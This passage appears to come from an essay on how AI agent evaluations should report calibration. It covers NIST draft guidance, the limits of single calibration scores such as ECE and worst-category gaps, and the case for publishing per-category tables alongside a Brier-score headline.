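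Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on the study by Rabanser and colleagues, points out that the draft does not cover asking an agent for its confidence and comparing the answer with its results. A report that followed the draft would therefore lack success predictions. The comment recommends that NIST add this comparison of confidence with results, measures that account for each task's difficulty, and a warning that grading errors can distort calibration more than they distort accuracy.

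The methods in AI 800-3 could produce proper intervals for a success rate in each category, but both of its measures are kinds of accuracy, and neither involves a prediction. The International Network's guidance recommends checking the calibration of the grader, but not the calibration of predictions about the agent. It leaves agent evaluations and the interpretation of results to other documents.

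NIST has another chance to include predictions in its draft on measuring how much AI helps people with a task. It released the draft on November 24 and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. NIST is taking comments until February 22. In the final version, it could ask evaluators to collect a forecast for each group beforehand, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for the laboratory trial.

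### One number or a table

Most readers of an evaluation will look at one number, and there are good reasons to give them one. Readers want to compare models, which is difficult with a table of eight columns. Such a table also lets a developer quote whichever result looks best. A single number based on 300 tasks is also less noisy than one based on 40.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose reporting one calibration score beside every benchmark result, and want reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw in the method. This would be much better than reporting no calibration score. But the predictor in the specimen report would get a nearly perfect ECE of 0.007 despite its errors within categories, so a developer could train a model to do well on this score without correcting any of those errors.

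Reporting the worst category's gap as the headline result would prevent errors in different categories from cancelling, but the largest gap partly reflects chance. Among 20 perfectly calibrated categories with 60 tasks each and success rates near 50%, the largest gap would typically be about 14 points. Using more categories would also tend to increase the largest gap, which would give evaluators a reason to use fewer.

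A better headline is the Brier score next to the score from predicting each category's own success rate, with the weights stated. For the specimen, both scores are 0.187, so the predictions were no more useful than a list of three success rates. Squared errors can't cancel between categories, and the baseline already accounts for software being easier than security.

Even that headline depends on the evaluator's mix of tasks. Suppose a security company expects 20% of its tasks to be software, 50% security and 30% research. Using the table, it can work out that the predictions would be too high by

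0.2 × (−10) + 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 25 = 15.5 points

with a margin of error of about 7.5. No single number for the original 300 tasks would have let the company calculate this, so the table has to be published whether or not there is a headline above it.
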